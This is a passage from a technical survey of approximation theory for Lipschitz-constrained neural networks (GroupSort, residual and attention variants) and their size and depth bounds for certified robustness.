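Every ℓ∞-constrained ReLU network differs from this score by at least 1/4 somewhere on the square where u and v lie between −1 and 1. This is because F equals |t| along the diagonal u = v = t, so the ReLU bound for |t| applies there.

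The form of F is typical, because every continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces is a maximum of minima of its own linear pieces. Both Tanielian and colleagues and Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, use this fact. If the function is 1-Lipschitz, its pieces have slopes of at most 1, so the first layer of a constrained network can compute them. Tanielian and colleagues conclude that GroupSort networks represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function exactly. This gives a more concrete route to Theorem 3, since these functions can approximate all other 1-Lipschitz functions.

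### Several outputs

Theorem 3 concerns a single output, while a classifier usually has one score per class. The result extends to several outputs if the ℓ∞ norm is used to measure differences between them, because a vector-valued function is then 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of its coordinates is. One can therefore approximate each coordinate separately and run the networks in parallel. Anil and colleagues state this extension for the case where the ℓ∞ norm is also used on the inputs.

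With the ℓ2 norm on the outputs, parallel networks give a weaker guarantee. The Lipschitz constant of the whole vector can exceed the largest constant of any single output by a factor of up to the square root of the number of outputs. Ten identical copies of a function with slope 1, for example, have a joint constant of √10. For this reason, *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), which uses GroupSort networks to solve partial differential equations, controls the Lipschitz constant of each output separately.

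This matters less for certification. If each class score is 1-Lipschitz and the margin is M, the certified radius is M/2 for any number of classes, as with the ℓ∞ certificate.

Given a classifier, let the score for each class be the distance to the edge of that class's region, positive inside and negative outside. These scores are 1-Lipschitz. At a point whose distance to the decision boundary is D, the highest score is D and the next-highest is −D, so the margin is 2D and the certified radius is D. By Theorem 3, GroupSort networks can approximate each score to within any η > 0 on a bounded set, which gives a certified radius of at least D − η. So for any classifier, there is a GroupSort network that makes the same predictions on that set, except within η of the boundary, and certifies nearly all of the classifier's robustness. In terms of which networks exist, norm constraints therefore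 do not force any loss of accuracy.

### Size and training

The theorem gives no bound on the size of the network, and following the proof literally would produce a very large one. Since f and each h_y are 1-Lipschitz, the difference between them changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so each set in the proof is guaranteed to contain only a ball of radius about ε/2. With the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 0.1, covering the unit square takes about 100 such balls. The proof then takes the maximum of 100 functions, each the minimum of 100 linear functions, so it uses 10,000 linear functions in all. With ten inputs instead of two, the total is 10²⁰. Much smaller constructions exist.

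The proof does not limit the depth either. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts this with the classical theorem, which needs only one hidden layer. Larger groups can reduce the depth needed, because one sorting layer can find the smallest of many values at once. When a piecewise linear function is written as a maximum of minima, a first sorting layer can compute all the minima and a second can compute the maximum, so two hidden layers are enough if the groups are large.

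The proof also doesn't provide a training method. It uses functions that match f at chosen points, which requires knowing f, whereas training has to find weights from examples by following gradients. Anil and colleagues report that FullSort is often harder to train than MaxMin, even though it can represent some functions more compactly. In their MNIST experiments, FullSort's test error was 4.88% under the ℓ∞ constraint and 2.06% with orthonormal weights, compared with 2.28% and 1.25% for MaxMin.

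The FullSort networks were worse classifiers even though they belong to a more expressive class. On bounded inputs, a FullSort network can compute the same function as any MaxMin network of the same width and depth, using the same weights and different biases. Good FullSort networks therefore existed, but training did not find them. Some of the difference may come from overfitting, because the errors were measured on test images.

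### Why stacking fails in the Euclidean norm

Anil and colleagues ran many of their experiments with weight matrices constrained in the ℓ2 norm, because such networks are often easier to train. Theorem 3 does not cover these networks. It allows Euclidean distances between inputs but constrains the later matrices in the ℓ∞ norm, and its proof fails if every matrix must have ℓ2 norm at most 1.

The problem arises where the two parallel networks read the same input. If A and B are their first matrices, the stacked matrix sends x to a vector whose squared length is

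‖Ax‖² + ‖Bx‖² ≤ 2‖x‖².

In the ℓ2 norm, stacking two matrices A and B of norm 1 can give a matrix of norm √2, and does if both preserve the length of the same vector. For example, A = B = (1) stacks to the column (1, 1). In the ℓ∞ norm, the length of the stacked output is the larger of ‖Ax‖_∞ and ‖Bx‖_∞, so the norm stays at 1. The later block-diagonal matrices don't have this problem in either norm, because each block acts on its own part of the vector.

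Dividing the stacked matrix by √2 restores the constraint, but the network then computes max(f, g)/√2, and no later layer can amplify the result. The shrinkage grows with the number of functions. Combining 16 networks this way can require dividing by √16 = 4, which leaves a slope of 1/4 where the target has a slope of 1.

The worked example runs into the same obstacle. Its first matrix stacks the identity on top of its negative, so it has ℓ2 norm √2. However, a different MaxMin network computes the same score within the ℓ2 constraint. It uses the identity

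F(u, v) = ½|u + v| − ½|u − v|.

The first matrix has ℓ2 norm 1 and produces (u + v)/2, −(u + v)/2, (u − v)/2 and −(u − v)/2. MaxMin turns these into ½|u + v|, −½|u + v|, ½|u − v| and −½|u − v|. The output row (½, −½, −½, ½), which also has ℓ2 norm 1, combines them into F. This network keeps the full slope because it uses both members of each sorted pair, while the stacking proof discards one.

Anil and colleagues found no Lipschitz function that ℓ2-constrained GroupSort networks failed to approximate in practice, but they left open whether these networks are universal. Goujon's theorem now implies that they are.

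## Euclidean distance, residual networks and transformers

Networks that certify ℓ2 radii usually bound the ℓ2 norm of every weight matrix, a case that the 2019 density theorem for GroupSort does not cover. Brau and colleagues classify the methods by where they impose this bound. Some add a training penalty that pushes each matrix towards orthogonality, so the bound holds only approximately. Most compute each matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula that guarantees a norm of at most 1. For example, exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. Other methods start from orthogonal matrices and choose each training step to keep them orthogonal.

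### The answer for the ℓ2 norm

Goujon's theorem about plain ReLU networks answered the question Anil and colleagues had left open. It also settled the case of several outputs. A month earlier, in October 2026, Brau and colleagues had described that case as unknown for any 1-Lipschitz architecture.

Let K be a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let f be a function, 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, from K to vectors of any length. For every ε > 0 there is a ReLU network N, with every weight matrix of ℓ2 norm at most 1, such that ‖N(x) − f(x)‖₂ < ε for all x in K. The same holds for GroupSort, because MaxMin networks can reproduce ReLU networks.

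Goujon's theorem allows any matrix of norm at most 1, while many practical methods require orthonormal ones. If the layers can be wider, a network with orthonormal matrices can compute the same function. Adding suitable rows beneath a matrix of norm at most 1 makes its columns orthonormal. For example, the 1 × 1 matrix (0.6) becomes the column (0.6, 0.8). Later layers pass on the extra neurons' values without using them. The last matrix needs orthonormal rows instead, so it gets extra columns, attached to neurons that are always zero.

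Image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position. The theorem does not cover networks restricted to such layers.

### How the proof avoids stacking

Goujon's proof combines networks through weighted averages instead of maxima, which avoids the factor of √2 that stacking introduces. It sends √α·x to one network and √(1 − α)·x to the other, for some α between 0 and 1. The squares of the two weights sum to 1, so this step has norm exactly 1. Rescaling each network's biases compensates for its smaller input, and combining the outputs with the same two weights gives exactly αN₁ + (1 − α)N₂.

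To approximate f on K, a 1-Lipschitz network only needs to be accurate at finitely many points. Choose sample points x_i so that every point of K is less than ε/3 from one of them. If the network sends each x_i to within ε/3 of f(x_i), its error is below ε on all of K, because the network and f each change by less than ε/3 between a point and its nearest sample.

The network then appends zeros to the input and moves each sample from (x_i, 0) to (0, f(x_i)) in J small steps. After k steps the sample is at

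(cᵏ cos(kθ)·x_i, cᵏ sin(kθ)·f(x_i)), with θ = 90°/J and c = cos θ.

For f(x) = |x|, the samples start on a horizontal line. The two halves of the line tilt upwards, form a V halfway through, and end on top of each other on the vertical axis.

Each step is a proximal map, which sends a point v to the point u that minimises φ(u) + ½‖u − v‖² for some convex function φ. Such maps satisfy ‖Δ′‖² ≤ Δ′·Δ, where Δ is the difference between two points before the step and Δ′ is the difference after it. This condition is stricter than being 1-Lipschitz. Turning Δ by an angle θ therefore multiplies its length by at most cos θ, which is why c appears in the formula. Over J steps, the combined factor is cᴶ. Two steps leave half the slope, ten leave 88% and a hundred leave 98.8%, so taking enough small steps makes the loss arbitrarily small.

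ReLU layers can approximate each proximal map by projecting repeatedly onto half-spaces and averaging with the starting point. Projecting onto a half-space moves every point outside it to the nearest point inside. To do this, a network rotates the coordinates so that the boundary is perpendicular to one axis, caps that coordinate at β, and rotates back. The cap is min(t, β) = β − ReLU(β − t). The other coordinates pass through as ReLU(t + B) − B, where B is large enough to keep t + B positive.

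Goujon produced the construction, the Lean proof and a first draft of the paper with help from a large language model. The construction may need a very deep network, since each of the J steps takes many rounds of projections.

The signed-distance argument from the previous section also applies to ℓ2-constrained networks if each class score has its own network. On a bounded set, their certified radii can come arbitrarily close to the best possible radii.

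### Residual blocks as gradient steps

Many image classifiers are residual networks, or ResNets, whose blocks add a correction to their input: x becomes x + F(x). If F is 1-Lipschitz, the general bound on a block's Lipschitz constant is 2, which grows to 2⁵⁰ over 50 blocks. Murari and colleagues study a block that avoids this growth:

Φ(x) = x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

This block is one step of gradient descent, with step size τ, on the convex function ½ Σ ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)², where w_i is the i-th row of W. The block is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖₂².

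To see why, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Near almost every input, the derivative of the block is I − τWᵀDW. The matrix WᵀDW is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖₂², so the eigenvalues of the derivative lie between 1 − τ‖W‖₂² and 1. The condition on τ keeps them between −1 and 1, so the derivative, which is symmetric, has ℓ2 norm at most 1.

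In one dimension, with W = 1 and b = 0, a step of τ = 1 gives min(x, 0), a projection onto a half-line. The largest allowed step, τ = 2, gives x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|. So this block exactly represents a function that no ℓ2-constrained ReLU network can. The impossibility theorem does not apply because the skip connection preserves the slope that ReLU removes.

With W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), b = 0 and τ = 2, a block can also compute MaxMin, which sorts (x₁, x₂) into (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)). For the input (1, 4), the neuron's value is 3/√2 and the block subtracts (−3, 3), which gives (4, 1).

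Murari and colleagues proved that networks of such blocks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on any closed and bounded set, if width and depth may grow. The networks apply an affine map Q, then blocks with ‖W‖₂ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2, and then take the inner product with a unit vector. One proof uses the restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Another shows that the networks represent every piecewise affine 1-Lipschitz function exactly. Q computes all the affine functions in such a function's max-min formula, and the blocks compare them in pairs. A maximum of ten minima, each over ten affine functions, takes a width of 100 and at most 18 blocks.

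This theorem does not constrain the norm of Q. It admits only networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole, but the bounds on their layers do not prove this property. If all 100 affine functions in the example have nearly the same slope of length 1, Q has norm close to 10, and the certificate from the product of the norms is about ten times too small. Murari and colleagues suggest penalizing slopes above 1 at sampled inputs during training, but this guarantees nothing at other inputs.

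Earlier residual networks constrained Q to norm 1, and Murari and colleagues say their theory does not show that these networks are universal. Goujon's theorem implies that they are universal, for any number of outputs if the last layer is a matrix of norm 1. On a bounded set, a block with τ = 2 and a large enough bias reflects every point and shifts it by a constant, and two such blocks can undo the shift. Every orthogonal matrix is a product of reflections, and a block with τ = 1 can apply ReLU to a single coordinate. Residual blocks can therefore reproduce Goujon's networks, padded so that their matrices are orthogonal. Q only has to append zeros to the input, and this map has norm 1.

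### A fixed width

Murari and colleagues also proved a density theorem for networks of width d + 3, where d is the number of inputs. For a 28 × 28 image the width is 787, however complicated the function is. The networks again have only one output, and their depth is unlimited.

The network's state consists of three numbers and a vector of length d that stores a copy of the input. Each block sorts the first two numbers, and the third holds an intermediate result. Linear maps between the blocks can recompute any affine function from the stored input, so the network no longer needs to hold all of their values at once.

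To evaluate the function max(min(u, v), min(−u, −v)) from the previous section at the point (3, −1), the network first computes min(3, −1) = −1 and moves it to the third position. It then computes −u and −v from the stored input and finds their minimum, −3. Finally, it compares the two results and returns the larger, −1.

The linear maps can copy values, so they are not 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm. Instead, for each of the four parts of the state, the ℓ2 norms of the matrix blocks that feed into it must add up to at most 1. Each part then remains a 1-Lipschitz function of the original input. The absolute values of the output weights also add up to at most 1, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. As in the 2019 theorem, the bound uses ℓ2 distances between inputs and a maximum over the parts of the state.

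This theorem covers networks whose weights directly provide a certificate, unlike the theorem with an unconstrained Q. Its proof uses only the sorting and the linear maps. The architecture also allows a gradient step on the stored vector, but the proof sets this step to the identity. Murari and colleagues expect that using it could make the networks more efficient.

### Attention with a Lipschitz bound

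Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, represent their input as a sequence of vectors called tokens. An attention layer updates a token x, the query, using the tokens y in its context. It gives each y a weight proportional to exp(Qx·Ky) and returns the weighted average of the vectors Vy, where Q, K and V are learned matrices.

This layer has no global Lipschitz constant, because the attention weights depend on products of tokens. If tokens are single numbers, Q = K = V = 1, and the context consists of −R and R, the layer maps a token x to R·tanh(Rx). The slope at x = 0 is R², which grows without limit as R increases.

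Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, replace this layer with another gradient step:

Γ(x) = x − η·(weighted average of Ay), with weights proportional to exp(x·Ay).

Because the same matrix A determines both the weights and the values, the weighted average is the gradient of a convex function of x, the logarithm of the average of exp(x·Ay) over the context. The derivative of the weighted average is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ay under the attention weights. If S is the largest possible length of Ay, the eigenvalues of this matrix lie between 0 and S², so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x whenever 0 ≤ η ≤ 2/S². In the example with R = 10, the largest allowed step is 0.02.

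If the token vectors become ten times as long, the largest allowed step becomes a hundred times smaller. Each layer therefore needs a bound on the length of the tokens it receives from the previous one, and Furuya and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is hard to estimate precisely.

Their density theorem treats the context as a probability distribution μ over tokens, so it applies to any number of tokens. The distance between two contexts is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that tokens must move to turn one distribution into the other. The target functions F(μ, x) have one output, are 1-Lipschitz in the query x for every fixed context, and are C-Lipschitz in the context for every fixed query. If the tokens come from a closed and bounded set, then for every C > 0, transformers that satisfy the same two Lipschitz bounds can approximate every such function to within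 any chosen error.

In self-attention, each token is both a query and part of the context. Moving one of n tokens by a distance δ changes the context by at most δ/n, so the output for that token changes by at most (1 + C/n)·δ. If every token moves by δ, each token's output changes by at most (1 + C)·δ.

The table compares the theorems. The last column shows whether the constraints on the individual layers are enough to guarantee the Lipschitz bound. A certificate that takes little compute requires this guarantee.

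| Theorem | Norm | Architecture | Outputs | Width | Depth | Bound from layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anil and colleagues | any ℓp on inputs, ℓ∞ afterwards | MaxMin | one; several if ℓ∞ throughout | unlimited | unlimited | yes |
| Goujon | ℓ2 | ReLU, hence also MaxMin | any number | unlimited | unlimited | yes |
| Murari and colleagues, growing width | ℓ2 | residual blocks, unconstrained first layer | one | unlimited | unlimited | no |
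| Murari and colleagues, fixed width | ℓ2 on inputs | residual blocks that sort, with linear maps between them | one | d + 3 | unlimited | yes |
| Furuya and colleagues | ℓ2 for the query, Wasserstein-1 for the context | gradient-step attention and residual blocks | one | unlimited | unlimited | no |

The transformer theorem leaves the first and last linear maps unconstrained. Like the ResNet theorem with growing width, it admits only networks that satisfy the bounds as a whole. The attention layers have a finite Lipschitz constant in the context, but the estimate in the proof grows exponentially with the product of ‖A‖₂ and the square of the largest token length, so multiplying such estimates over many layers would give useless certificates.

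Deployed transformers also differ from this architecture. They learn the value matrix separately from the query and key matrices, use several attention heads, and usually add the attention output without limiting the step size. Most normalise their tokens, and Brau and colleagues point out that the gain of standard layer normalisation grows without bound as the variance within a token approaches zero. Language models typically use a causal mask, which hides later tokens, whereas the theorem's layer averages over the whole context.

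Other researchers have replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance, which makes attention Lipschitz, but the bound worsens with sequence length. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Furuya and colleagues expect that extending their theorem to several outputs will need a new method, because their proof uses maxima and minima, and vectors have no natural order. Goujon's proof does not need one, but it covers only networks without attention.

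## How large a Lipschitz-constrained network must be

The density theorem for GroupSort does not specify how large the network must be. Tanielian and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to give an upper bound. They started from piecewise linear functions, which GroupSort networks can represent exactly.

### Piecewise linear functions

A 1-Lipschitz function made of m linear pieces can be written as a maximum of minima of those pieces. Let M be the number of regions in which the pieces, extended over the whole space, keep the same order from lowest to highest. The formula needs at most M minima, each over at most m pieces. A MaxMin layer compares values in pairs, which halves the number of candidates, so ⌈log₂ m⌉ + ⌈log₂ M⌉ hidden layers with at most 3mM + M − 1 neurons in total are enough to compute the function.

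M can be far larger than m. For ten pieces in the plane, the general bound allows M = 2,500, which gives 16 hidden layers and 77,499 neurons. If each piece occupies a convex region, ten minima are enough, and the bound drops to 8 hidden layers and 309 neurons for any number of inputs.

These bounds are loose. For a function of one variable with 32 pieces, the upper bound is 3,103 neurons, while a lower bound, which comes from counting the pieces a network can produce, is 5. In an experiment, a network with 19 hidden layers of 50 neurons each learned to reproduce such a function almost perfectly.

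Sorting larger groups reduces the depth. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* proves that FullSort networks with two hidden layers and weight matrices of ℓ∞ norm 1 can approximate every function that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. The proof evaluates the formula with two sorts and uses the biases to keep the groups separate, the same method that lets FullSort reproduce MaxMin. The depth is the same for every function and every accuracy, but the width still equals the number of linear functions in the formula, counting repeats.

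One hidden layer is probably not enough. Such a network sorts only once and then applies the same weights to the sorted values at every input, so it cannot discard some values before comparing the rest. The paper's experiments also suggest that one layer is too few, though they don't prove it. Networks with one hidden layer failed to learn a simple roof shape made of three planes, which two hidden layers can represent exactly.

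### One pyramid per grid point

Most Lipschitz functions are not piecewise linear, so the network has to approximate them. For a 1-Lipschitz function on the unit cube with q ≥ 2 inputs and an error of ε, Tanielian and colleagues give a bound of order (2√q/ε)^(q²) on the number of neurons. With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10¹⁸⁰.

A much smaller network exists. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* constructs it for any function f that satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·‖x − y‖_∞. Lay a grid of spacing h over the cube, and for each grid point a take the function

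f(a) + K·‖x − a‖_∞.

Each grid point has a function whose graph is an upside-down pyramid with its tip on the graph of f. No pyramid dips below f, because f cannot rise faster than the pyramid does. Any x is within h/2 of a grid point. Between that point and x, the pyramid rises by at most Kh/2 and f falls by at most Kh/2, so the minimum of all the pyramids is at most Kh above f.

A MaxMin network can process the grid points in sequence, computing the height of each pyramid and keeping the lowest so far. It only has to store the input and this minimum, so its width depends on q but not on the accuracy. Its depth, and hence its number of parameters, is proportional to the number of grid points, about h^(−q). With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, there are 121 grid points for two inputs and about 10¹⁰ for ten.

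The hidden layers compute the minimum divided by K, and the absolute values of the weights in each row sum to at most 1. The output layer then multiplies by K. If K ≥ 1, the Lipschitz constant certified from the weights is therefore K, the same as the target's, however small ε is.

### Smoother targets

Smoother functions need fewer grid points. Smoothness is usually measured by the Hölder smoothness α. If α is a whole number, the function and all its partial derivatives up to order α are bounded by a fixed constant. If α is fractional, such as 2.5, the derivatives up to order 2 are bounded, and those of order 2 change by at most a constant times ‖x − y‖^0.5 between points x and y. If α is below 1, the function itself changes by at most a constant times ‖x − y‖^α, so it may be infinitely steep at some points, as √x is at zero.

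The main theorem of the paper says that MaxMin networks whose hidden rows have absolute sums of at most 1 can reach error ε, up to a constant factor, with about

ε^(−q/α)

parameters. The exponent comes from replacing each grid value with a Taylor polynomial, which has an error of about h^α at distance h. An error of ε therefore allows a spacing of h = ε^(1/α), and the grid has h^(−q) points. Ignoring constants, with q = 10 and ε = 0.1:

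- at α = 1, the spacing is 0.1 and the network needs 10¹⁰ parameters
- at α = 5, the spacing is 0.63 and it needs 100.

The constants depend on q and α, so 100 is not a realistic network size, but comparing the two numbers shows how strongly the size depends on smoothness.

Smoothness also determines which Lipschitz bound the network can have and what shape it may take:

| Smoothness | Shape of the network | Lipschitz bound from the weights |
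| --- | --- | --- |
| α < 1 | fixed width, growing depth | grows like ε^(−(1−α)/α) |
| α = 1 | fixed width, growing depth | constant |
| α = 1 | growing width w | grows like log(1/ε) + w^(1−1/q) |
| α > 1 | width may grow, within limits | constant |

For α < 1, the bound must grow because the target may have no Lipschitz constant. For α > 1, width can replace much of the depth only if the target is smooth enough, and a depth of order log²(1/ε) is sufficient if 2α ≥ q + 1. With q = 10, α = 2 and ε = 0.1, again ignoring constants, the formula gives 100,000 parameters, and the shallowest network the theorem allows has about 7,700 layers of width 4.

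The proof for α > 1 has to combine the Taylor polynomials without creating steep slopes. It starts with a coarse grid and adds corrections from finer and finer ones. A correction at spacing h consists of bumps with height about h^α and width about h, so its slope is about h^(α−1). For α = 2, repeatedly halving the spacing gives slopes proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/4, ..., so their sum stays below twice the first. For α = 1, every scale contributes the same slope, so the total grows with the number of scales, which produces the logarithm in the table.

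### What the constant does to a certificate

For α > 1, the theorem guarantees a Lipschitz bound C that does not depend on ε. It gives no numerical value for C, which need not equal the target's own Lipschitz constant.

For a given margin, the certified radius is inversely proportional to the network's Lipschitz bound C. Suppose the ideal class scores are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm and have a margin of 1 at some image, which certifies a radius of 0.5. Networks that approximate each score to within ε = 0.1 have a margin of at least 0.8. A margin of 0.8 certifies a radius of 0.4 if C = 1, but only 0.08 if C = 5. Reducing ε raises the guaranteed margin towards 1, but with C = 5 the certified radius then approaches only 0.1.

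The pyramid construction avoids this loss. It also applies to smooth targets, since they are Lipschitz, but it makes no use of their smoothness. In the example with ten inputs, the known constructions either use about 10¹⁰ parameters and keep the full radius, or use about 100 and divide the radius by an unknown constant. It is still an open question whether a network can have both the small size and the full radius.

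### Why much smaller networks cannot do it

A counting argument shows that the exponent q/α is the best possible for these networks. We can divide the cube into cells of side ε^(1/α) and put a smooth bump of height about ε in each cell, pointing up or down. The cells are just wide enough to keep the bumps' derivatives bounded. There are about ε^(−q/α) cells, so the number of patterns is 2 raised to that power. Any two patterns differ by about 2ε somewhere, so one network cannot be much closer than ε to both.

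Now count the networks. Round each of the S parameters to a fine grid of values. The hidden layers do not amplify errors, so rounding to a precision of some fixed power of ε changes the output very little. If the parameters themselves are no larger than some power of 1/ε, each one has a number of possible values that is also a power of 1/ε, and so carries about log(1/ε) bits. The whole network carries about S·log(1/ε) bits, while specifying a pattern takes ε^(−q/α) bits. Hence, up to a constant,

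S ≥ ε^(−q/α) / log(1/ε).

The argument compares the covering numbers of the targets and the networks. The covering number of a class is the smallest number of functions needed for every member of the class to be within ε of at least one of them. For α > 1, the constructions with a constant Lipschitz bound match the resulting limit up to the logarithm. The pyramid construction does the same for α = 1. In that case the shape of the network matters, because with three or more inputs, wide networks of depth about log² w cannot reach the same rate if their Lipschitz bound stays fixed.

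### The constraint or the dimension

An exponent that grows with the number of inputs is known as the curse of dimensionality, and ordinary networks suffer from it too. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* gives the best known error for unconstrained ReLU networks of width W and depth D as about (WD)^(−2α/q), up to logarithms. At a fixed width, the number of parameters is proportional to D, so an error of ε takes about ε^(−q/(2α)) parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the comparison at ε = 0.1 is:

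| Inputs q | Smoothness α | Unconstrained deep ReLU | Constrained MaxMin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 784 | 1 | 10³⁹² | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

The Lipschitz constraint squares the number of parameters needed. But with 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, even an unconstrained network that could approximate every Lipschitz function would be too large to build.

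The unconstrained networks' advantage comes from bit extraction, which stores many Taylor coefficients in the digits of a few weights and uses steep layers to read them out. The product of the layer norms grows without limit as the stored precision increases. Constrained networks cannot use bit extraction because their layers do not amplify small differences between weights, so by the counting argument each weight can store only about log(1/ε) bits. Yarotsky's earlier ReLU construction (2017) needs about ε^(−q) neurons for α = 1, up to a logarithmic factor, and the exponent for constrained networks is no larger.

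Even without bit extraction, standard constructions have enormous norm products. They build multiplication from squaring, and approximate x² by composing a sawtooth function with itself. Ten compositions bring the error on [0, 1] below 3 × 10⁻⁷. But each copy of the sawtooth has a norm product of 6√2, so ten copies have a norm product of about 2 × 10⁹. The slope of x² on this interval is at most 2.

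MaxMin networks can compute the same approximation with hidden matrices of ℓ∞ norm 1. Start with v₀ = x and fold repeatedly:

v_i = min(v_{i−1}, 2^(1−i) − v_{i−1}).

Every v_i has slopes of only 1 and −1, and x − v₁/2 − v₂/4 − v₃/8 − … converges to x². At x = 1/2, for example, v₁ = 1/2 and all later terms are zero, so the series equals 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

For the ℓ2 norm, Goujon's theorem gives no network size. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression* states a rate for ReLU networks under its modified norm product, which ignores combinations of neurons that can never be active together. With the width and the bound on this product fixed, these networks approximate sufficiently smooth functions with an error of about D^(−α/q), up to logarithmic factors, which is the same exponent as for MaxMin networks. The public version of the paper only sketches the proof.

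The constraint also need not slow down learning from examples. If the target has smoothness α and training finds the constrained MaxMin network with the smallest squared error on n noisy examples, the expected squared error on new inputs falls as n^(−2α/(2α+q)), up to logarithmic factors. No method can achieve a better exponent over all such targets. With ten inputs (q = 10), halving the error takes about 64 times as many examples at α = 1 and four times as many at α = 5.

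All these rates describe the hardest function in a very large class, and a good image classifier may be much easier to approximate. For example, it could be a composition of functions that each depend on only a few variables. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* outlines how the number of variables in each function would then replace q in the learning rate, but leaves the details to future work.

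### Activations that act on single neurons

Under the ℓ∞ constraint, increasing a network's size cannot compensate for an unsuitable activation. Huster and colleagues proved an impossibility result for ReLU, and Neumayer and colleagues left open whether learnable splines could do better. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that no 1-Lipschitz activation acting on single neurons is enough, including the absolute value and every 1-Lipschitz spline.

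Zhang and colleagues use Boolean functions as examples, which assign 0 or 1 to each list of d zeros and ones. Any two different lists are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest example is 1-Lipschitz with a margin of 1, and certifies a radius of 1/2. They consider symmetric Boolean functions, such as AND, OR and majority, whose value depends only on the number of ones. For every non-constant symmetric function, there is a set of examples on which no ℓ∞-constrained network with these activations certifies a radius above 1/(2d) at every example.

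For OR, the examples are the all-zero list and the d lists with a single one. Go from the all-zero list to each of the others in turn, and add up the absolute changes in one neuron:

1. In the first layer, switching on input i changes the neuron's weighted sum by |w_i|. The absolute weights sum to at most 1, so the total over all d moves is at most 1.
2. A 1-Lipschitz activation cannot increase any of these changes.
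3. In later layers, the absolute weights again sum to at most 1, so the total stays at most 1.

The two class scores therefore change by at most 2 in total over the d moves, so on at least one move they change by at most 2/d. The all-zero list and the list at the end of that move belong to different classes, so their margins add up to at most 2/d, and at least one margin is at most 1/d. That margin certifies a radius of at most 1/(2d). With 784 inputs, the radius is at most about 0.0006 instead of 0.5.

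The same argument applies to order statistics, the functions that return the k-th largest of d inputs, of which the maximum and minimum are the simplest. Every one of these networks, whatever its size, has an error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) somewhere on the unit cube. The constant function 1/2 has a maximum error of 1/2, so for large d these networks can barely improve on it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that preserving the gradient's length is not enough in the ℓ∞ norm, since the absolute value preserves it and still fails. The network also needs an operation that compares neurons. This does not conflict with Goujon's theorem, which concerns the ℓ2 norm.

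### How deep MaxMin networks must be

MaxMin does compare neurons, but only two at a time. In the argument above, each hidden MaxMin layer can double the total change, because each of its outputs depends on two weighted sums. With L hidden layers, the error on any order statistic of d inputs is therefore at least

½·(1 − 2^L/d).

For 784 inputs, the error in approximating the maximum is at least 0.49 with four hidden layers and at least 0.34 with eight, no matter how wide the layers are. Computing the maximum exactly takes ten hidden layers, since each layer can halve the number of candidates. For d inputs, a depth proportional to log d is enough for every order statistic.

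Some Boolean functions require far more depth. Zhang and colleagues proved that representing all Boolean functions of d inputs requires a depth at least proportional to d. They first showed that if a MaxMin network represents a Boolean function, so does one of the same shape in which every row of weights has at most one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a network is a logic circuit made of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates. A circuit with M layers and one output has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates. Shannon showed that most Boolean functions of d inputs need on the order of 2^d/d gates, so M must grow at least in proportion to d. A depth proportional to d is also sufficient.

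MaxMin networks whose depth grows more slowly than the number of inputs therefore cannot approximate all 1-Lipschitz functions, even with unlimited width. But most Boolean functions look like random tables of zeros and ones, and there is little reason to expect an image classifier to resemble them. The bound for order statistics is more worrying, because taking a maximum over many features is natural for a classifier.

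Depth must also grow with accuracy. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* shows this for functions of one variable, using sine waves with maximum slope 1 and increasingly many oscillations. Each MaxMin layer can at most double a bound on the total variation of the slope. A network with a fixed Lipschitz bound therefore needs depth at least of order log(1/ε) to reach error ε.

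A network does not need to be deep if it uses a different kind of neuron, the ℓ∞-distance neuron, which computes ‖x − w‖_∞ + b with learned w and b. Two layers of these neurons can represent every Boolean function and every order statistic. They can also compute the maximum of f(a) − ‖x − a‖_∞ over all grid points a, which approximates a 1-Lipschitz function f from below, as the pyramids do from above. However, the two-layer construction for the median of d inputs uses a number of neurons that grows exponentially with d, while deeper networks of the same kind need only polynomially many.

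Zhang and colleagues suspect that earlier MaxMin networks, which had at most four layers, gave poor ℓ∞ certificates because they were too shallow. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a GroupSort network achieved only trivial certified accuracy, while their own architecture, which sorts all the inputs of every neuron, reached 93.40%. The two networks also differ in how easy they are to train, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

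## Building ReLU networks that interval arithmetic can certify

IBP can return different bounds for two networks that compute the same function, as in the example by Baader and colleagues of a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 between x = 0 and x = 1. The following pair of formulas reproduces their bounds on the input interval [0, 1]:

- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))
- ReLU(1 − (3/2)·ReLU(x) + (1/2)·ReLU(x)), where the two copies of ReLU(x) are separate neurons.

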